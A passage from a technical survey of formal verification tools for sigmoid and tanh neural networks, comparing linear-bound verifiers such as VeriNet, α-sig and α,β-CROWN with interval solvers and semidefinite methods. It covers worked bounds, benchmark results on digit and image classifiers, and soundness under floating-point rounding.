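An unsat answer may also be easier to check in cvc5, because the solver can produce proofs for incremental linearisation. *Formalization of a Proof Calculus for Incremental Linearization* (2026) formalises the rules behind these proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. However, cvc5 never reached an unsat answer on the motor-temperature networks with sigmoids.

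## Verifiers that bound each layer with linear functions

The main alternative to an interval solver encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines instead of in a box. The verifier propagates these linear bounds through the network, so it keeps much of the correlation between neurons that intervals lose. It splits the problem into subproblems only if the resulting bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds. Each pass through the network takes more computation than an interval pass, but the verifier usually needs far fewer passes.

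### Two lines around one sigmoid

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u. The verifier needs one line that stays above the sigmoid on this interval and one that stays below it. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, work out which upper line leaves the smallest area above the curve. Their tool VeriNet, from 2020, tries three lines in order:

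1. The chord, which joins the two ends of the curve. It is a valid upper bound if its slope is at most the sigmoid's slope at u. No valid line can be lower, because every valid line has to clear both ends.
2. The tangent at the midpoint (l + u)/2, if it is not below the curve at l.
3. The tangent that passes through the left end of the curve.

The midpoint appears because the area under a line equals the interval's length times the line's height at the midpoint. No valid line can be lower than the curve there, and the tangent touches the curve at that point.

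The third line has no closed formula, so VeriNet approaches it step by step. It starts at u, calculates the slope of the chord from the left end to the current point, and moves to the positive z at which the sigmoid has that slope. For the interval [−2, 2], the first three steps lead to 1.068, 0.920 and 0.917. The tangent at each of these points is already a valid upper bound, so VeriNet can stop after any step. With outward rounding, the result is

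h ≤ 0.5274 + 0.204z.

Because sig(−z) = 1 − sig(z), the matching lower line is h ≥ 0.4726 + 0.204z.

### The two-neuron network again

Take h1 = sig(4x − 2), h2 = sig(2 − 4x) and y = h1 + h2 once more, with x in [0, 1]. Both weighted sums lie in [−2, 2], so the upper line applies to both neurons:

h1 ≤ 0.5274 + 0.204(4x − 2), and h2 ≤ 0.5274 + 0.204(2 − 4x).

When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1.0548, while interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 1.762. A single forward pass with linear bounds therefore proves y < 1.2.

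To prove y < 1.05, the verifier has to split x at 0.5. In the lower half, the first weighted sum lies in [−2, 0], where the chord is valid, and the second lies in [0, 2], where the midpoint tangent is valid. Together they give y ≤ 1.047, and the upper half gives the same bound by symmetry. The table compares the bounds on y from forward passes alone when x is cut into equal parts.

| Parts of x | Upper limit of y, intervals | Upper limit of y, lines |
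|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.762 | 1.055 |
| 2 | 1.381 | 1.047 |
| 4 | 1.232 | 1.012 |

A solver that always cuts at the midpoint needs 24 boxes to prove y < 1.05 using forward intervals alone, but two using linear bounds.

For a single neuron, a line can be worse than an interval. At z = 2, the upper line allows h to reach 0.935, while the interval's upper bound is 0.881. The lines help only when a later sum combines several neurons that depend on the same inputs. They also depend on l and u, which the verifier calculates from the bounds on earlier layers. Loose bounds in an early layer therefore still lead to loose lines in later ones, so depth remains a problem.

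### What one pass costs

For each node, VeriNet stores one linear function of the inputs and an error term for every node in the earlier layers. Each error term is how far the node's value could rise or fall if the earlier node's sigmoid follows its upper line instead of its lower one. VeriNet multiplies all these terms by the weight matrix to move to the next layer.

For L hidden layers of n nodes, computing the error terms alone takes about n³L(L − 1)/2 multiplications, whereas an interval pass does work proportional to the (L − 1)n² weights between those layers. With six layers of 500 nodes, that is about 1.9 billion multiplications, compared with 1.25 million weights. The time per box therefore grows faster with width than it does for intervals, and it grows with the square of the depth. Modern processors multiply matrices very efficiently, which reduces the difference in time.

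If the bounds do not prove the property, VeriNet uses a linear programming solver to find an input that could violate it under those bounds. It runs the network on that input and, if the violation is not real, searches nearby for a real one by gradient descent. If that search fails, it splits the interval of the hidden node whose error terms most affect the relevant output bounds, at the point where the sigmoid is halfway between its lowest and highest values on that interval. Splitting hidden nodes suits images because a few hidden nodes may cause most of the looseness in the bounds, and splitting the ranges of 784 pixels is impractical.

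### Tuning the slope

The line that encloses the smallest area does not always give the tightest bound for the whole network. In the lower half of the two-neuron example, the chord has a slope of 0.1904 and the midpoint tangent has one of 0.1966, so x does not quite cancel. A tangent with the chord's slope encloses a larger area but lowers the bound on y from 1.047 to 1.041.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, let an optimiser choose the slopes. An upper tangent with slope a touches the sigmoid at

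t = arcosh(1/(2a) − 1),

and crosses the vertical axis at sig(t) − a·t. With this formula, each line has only one free number. Their method, α-sig, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent until the bound on the output stops improving. A valid slope gives a valid bound at every step, so an early stop costs precision but not correctness.

Anyone who reimplements α-sig should correct the printed test for when to use the chord. It compares the endpoints of the input interval instead of the sigmoid's values at those endpoints. The printed condition can never hold, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. On an interval such as [−2, 0], a program that follows the printed test would use a tangent where only the chord is valid, and the resulting upper bound could lie below the curve.

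Chevalier and colleagues measured how long α-sig and α-CROWN took to bound random networks with four sigmoid layers and inputs between −1 and 1. α-CROWN is the bounding method used by the verifier α,β-CROWN. They gave each method 300 steps.

| Nodes per layer | α-CROWN: seconds | α-sig: seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.41 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 38.33 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 37.90 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 53.42 | 2.65 |
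| 1,000 | 82.90 | 9.98 |

Widening the layers from 100 to 1,000 nodes multiplies the number of weights between them by 100. It multiplied α-sig's time by 25 and α-CROWN's by only about two. On the widest networks, the two methods' bounds differed by about one percent or less. On networks with 5 or 10 nodes per layer, α-sig's bounds were sometimes more than 30 percent worse, which Chevalier and colleagues attribute to α-sig starting from plain intervals.

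These times are for a single box, with no property to prove and no splitting. They give only the time per box, which must be multiplied by the number of boxes to get the total time. Even so, bounding 4,000 sigmoids in ten seconds is far beyond anything measured with iSAT or dReal.

### Splitting sigmoids in α,β-CROWN and Marabou

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which extends α,β-CROWN's splitting from ReLU to a wide class of functions. According to Chevalier and colleagues, GenBaB covers sigmoid, tanh, sine, the GELU activation function and products of two variables. It chooses good splitting points in advance and bounds each piece with fixed lines. For sine, GELU and products, it can also tune the lines during the run. The extended version of α,β-CROWN that beat dReal on control problems belongs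 to the same line of work.

Marabou is an SMT solver built for neural networks that accepts sigmoids as well as ReLU. Like the linear verifiers, and unlike iSAT, it relies on linear constraints, which it solves with the simplex algorithm. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2023), Marabou developers Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett and their colleagues proposed a way to refine approximations of S-shaped functions. The solver looks for a counterexample in the relaxed network and tightens the bounds where the counterexample contradicts the real function. NeVer and MathSAT refine their approximations on the same principle.

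### Success rates on larger networks

These verifiers have been tested on networks several times larger than those iSAT has handled. Henriksen and Lomuscio ran VeriNet on a sigmoid network and a tanh network that classify digits, each with 3,000 hidden nodes, with a limit of one hour per query. VeriNet proved robustness for significantly more images than DeepPoly, an earlier method that uses linear bounds but never splits. Henriksen and Lomuscio report the percentages of images proved robust only in a plot.

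König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, gives exact counts for older versions of four tools. The test covered six sigmoid and six tanh networks that classify digits, and the same number of each for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Half of the networks had six layers of 500 nodes and half were convolutional. For each query, a tool had 3,600 seconds to determine whether one image keeps its label if every pixel changes by at most 0.012. Each network was tested on 100 images, so each column of the table covers 600 queries.

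| Tool | Hardware | Digits, sigmoid | Digits, tanh | Photographs, sigmoid | Photographs, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | one processor core | 581 | 556 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou | one processor core | 0 | not run | 0 | not run |
| α,β-CROWN | graphics processor | 306 | 319 | 538 | 497 |
| MN-BaB | graphics processor | 305 | 0 | 338 | 0 |

VeriNet took 55 seconds on average for the sigmoid digit queries it solved. Of its 581 answers, 544 were proofs, each ruling out all nine wrong digits. iSAT proved a third of its queries on digit networks, with a slightly smaller pixel change (0.01), a time limit four times as long and only one wrong digit to rule out per query. But the networks differ, and four of König's six were trained on deliberately altered images (adversarial training), which usually widens the margin. The comparison therefore suggests a large advantage for linear bounds but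 cannot establish its size.

α,β-CROWN's average of 13 seconds on the sigmoid digits hides a sharper pattern. The average covers 307 queries, including one that α,β-CROWN did not solve and that König counted as 3,600 seconds. Without that query, the average falls to about one second. The tool either finished almost at once or, on nearly half of the 600 queries, failed altogether.

Many failures in this study were unrelated to the difficulty of the proof. MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that bounds several neurons jointly, returned an error on every tanh query. König sorts failures into timeouts, memory failures and other errors. Marabou's 600 failures on sigmoid digit networks fall into two of these categories, with 286 in one and 314 in the other, so at most 314 were timeouts. König limited the CPU-based tools to 3 gigabytes of memory and used a common interface that did not include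 the latest version of VeriNet. Every tool also ran with its default settings, so a specialist might get far better results from Marabou.

The results on photographs are mostly counterexamples, so a high share of solved queries does not imply many proofs. Of the 547 sigmoid queries that at least one tool running on a graphics processor solved, 481 had a counterexample and 66 had a proof. For tanh, only three of the 497 answers were proofs.

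Tools look better in the annual competition because developers can tune them. The 2022 edition included image networks with sigmoid and tanh. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 8 teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, but overall scores on such a mixed set are a weak guide to performance on sigmoids. Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026) announced the seventh edition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon. There seems to be no published report on its results yet.

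### Growth with depth in Verisig

Two studies vary depth and width directly, using methods related but not identical to linear bounds. In *Verisig*, Ivanov and colleagues use the fact that the sigmoid s satisfies the differential equation ds/dz = s(1 − s). Their tool turns each layer into a small system that evolves over time, and Flow\*, a program for analysing such systems, encloses all the states that system can reach. The network's equations can then be combined with those of the machine it controls.

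For comparison, they wrote the same networks as mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solved these programs with the optimiser Gurobi. This encoding approximates each sigmoid by about 100 straight pieces and uses a yes-or-no variable for each piece. A network with ten layers of 128 neurons would need 128,000 of these variables.

The test networks steer an underpowered car up a hill and have two to ten layers of 16 to 128 neurons. Verisig and the mixed-integer encoding both had to bound the network's output for a car starting at rest between positions −0.52 and −0.5. Ivanov and colleagues adjusted the methods to have similar approximation errors. Verisig's running time grew linearly with the number of layers, while the mixed-integer encoding's grew exponentially. But the mixed-integer encoding was faster on small networks and on wide networks with few layers.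 At one width, it solved the nine-layer network much faster than the eight-layer one.

Verisig's time grows linearly because it passes through the network once and repeats the same kind of calculation in each layer, whereas the optimiser searches through combinations of pieces. Verisig's time is therefore comparable to the time for one box. One box was enough because the input was a single number in a very narrow range. To verify the car's whole trip from starting positions between −0.6 and −0.4, Ivanov and colleagues had to split that range into parts. Most parts took 10 to 15 minutes. The proof failed for the leftmost part, where they then found a real counterexample.

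### Growth with width in semidefinite methods

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, enclose the sigmoid with products of lines instead of single lines. The simplest such constraint is

(h − 0.5)(0.5 + 0.25z − h) ≥ 0,

which keeps h between 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.25z for positive z and between 0.5 + 0.25z and 0.5 for negative z. They use two tighter constraints of this type for each sigmoid. A bound on the output then follows from a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns include matrices that may have no negative eigenvalues. Such programs can give tighter bounds than linear ones but generally scale worse.

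Running time depends mainly on the size of the matrices. Each constraint links a node only to the layer before it, so a chain of small matrices, each covering two neighbouring layers, can replace one large matrix. For 100 layers of eight nodes, a matrix with about 800 rows becomes roughly 100 matrices with 17 rows each. Running time therefore grows more slowly with depth, which adds more small matrices, than with width, which enlarges the existing ones. The same was true of Verisig.

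Newton and Papachristodoulou tested the sparse method on random networks, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. They added layers to networks with two and with eight nodes per layer, then widened networks with 100 layers. With the simplest settings, the sparse method handled much larger networks than the older version with one large matrix in all these tests, though it scaled less well with eight nodes per layer than with two. With more precise settings, it scaled worse than the older version on the sigmoid networks with eight nodes per layer.

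Random deep networks may be unusually easy to bound tightly. In a separate accuracy test on a sigmoid network with ten layers of 50 nodes, the output range shrank almost to a single point. A trained network's output has to vary with its input, so the good bounds in that test may not carry over to trained networks.

### What the user gives up

VeriNet is complete for ReLU networks, where splitting a node at zero makes its bounds exact, but not for sigmoid networks, where splitting only tightens them. iSAT cannot decide every sigmoid query either, so a user loses little by switching from it to VeriNet, which confirms its counterexamples by running the network on them. Switching from dReal does mean losing the guarantee of an answer within a chosen tolerance.

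Rounding errors are a more serious problem. Interval solvers round every bound outward, but Henriksen and Lomuscio state that neither VeriNet nor Marabou is sound for floating-point arithmetic, whereas DeepPoly is. In the example above, rounding 0.5274 to 0.527 would push the upper line below the curve near z = 0.92. Errors in double precision are far smaller, and Henriksen and Lomuscio knew of no published case in which they had led to a wrong robustness result. The risk is probably negligible for a property that holds with a comfortable margin, but someone would still have to show that for a safety certificate.

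The third loss is that the user can ask fewer kinds of query. VeriNet takes a range for each input and a comparison between outputs. The braking query instead limits the gap g between the trains, but a change of variables can make g an input. Since x_r = x_h + g, the first layer can take v, x_h and g as its inputs after a small change to its weights. Apart from the end of the track, the allowed inputs then form a box, and a linear verifier could take the query directly. The same change would probably help iSAT, which would no longer have to cover a long diagonal strip with boxes.

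Other requirements do not simplify this way. The rule behind the braking networks' training data requires braking whenever v² > 1.4(g − 400), with v in metres per second and g in metres. iSAT and dReal accept this condition directly, along with any "and", "or" or "if" that the user adds. Because the region has a curved edge, a verifier limited to boxes can only cover it piece by piece. GenBaB handles products, so α,β-CROWN could in principle calculate v² as an extra node, but someone would have to build that model.

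Interval SMT solvers remain useful for small networks inside larger formulas, such as one that combines a controller with its physical equations and operating modes. They also suit unusual activation functions that lack good linear bounds, and cases where the proof must account for rounding. For an ordinary robustness or range query on a sigmoid network with hundreds of nodes or more, a linear verifier is the better first choice.
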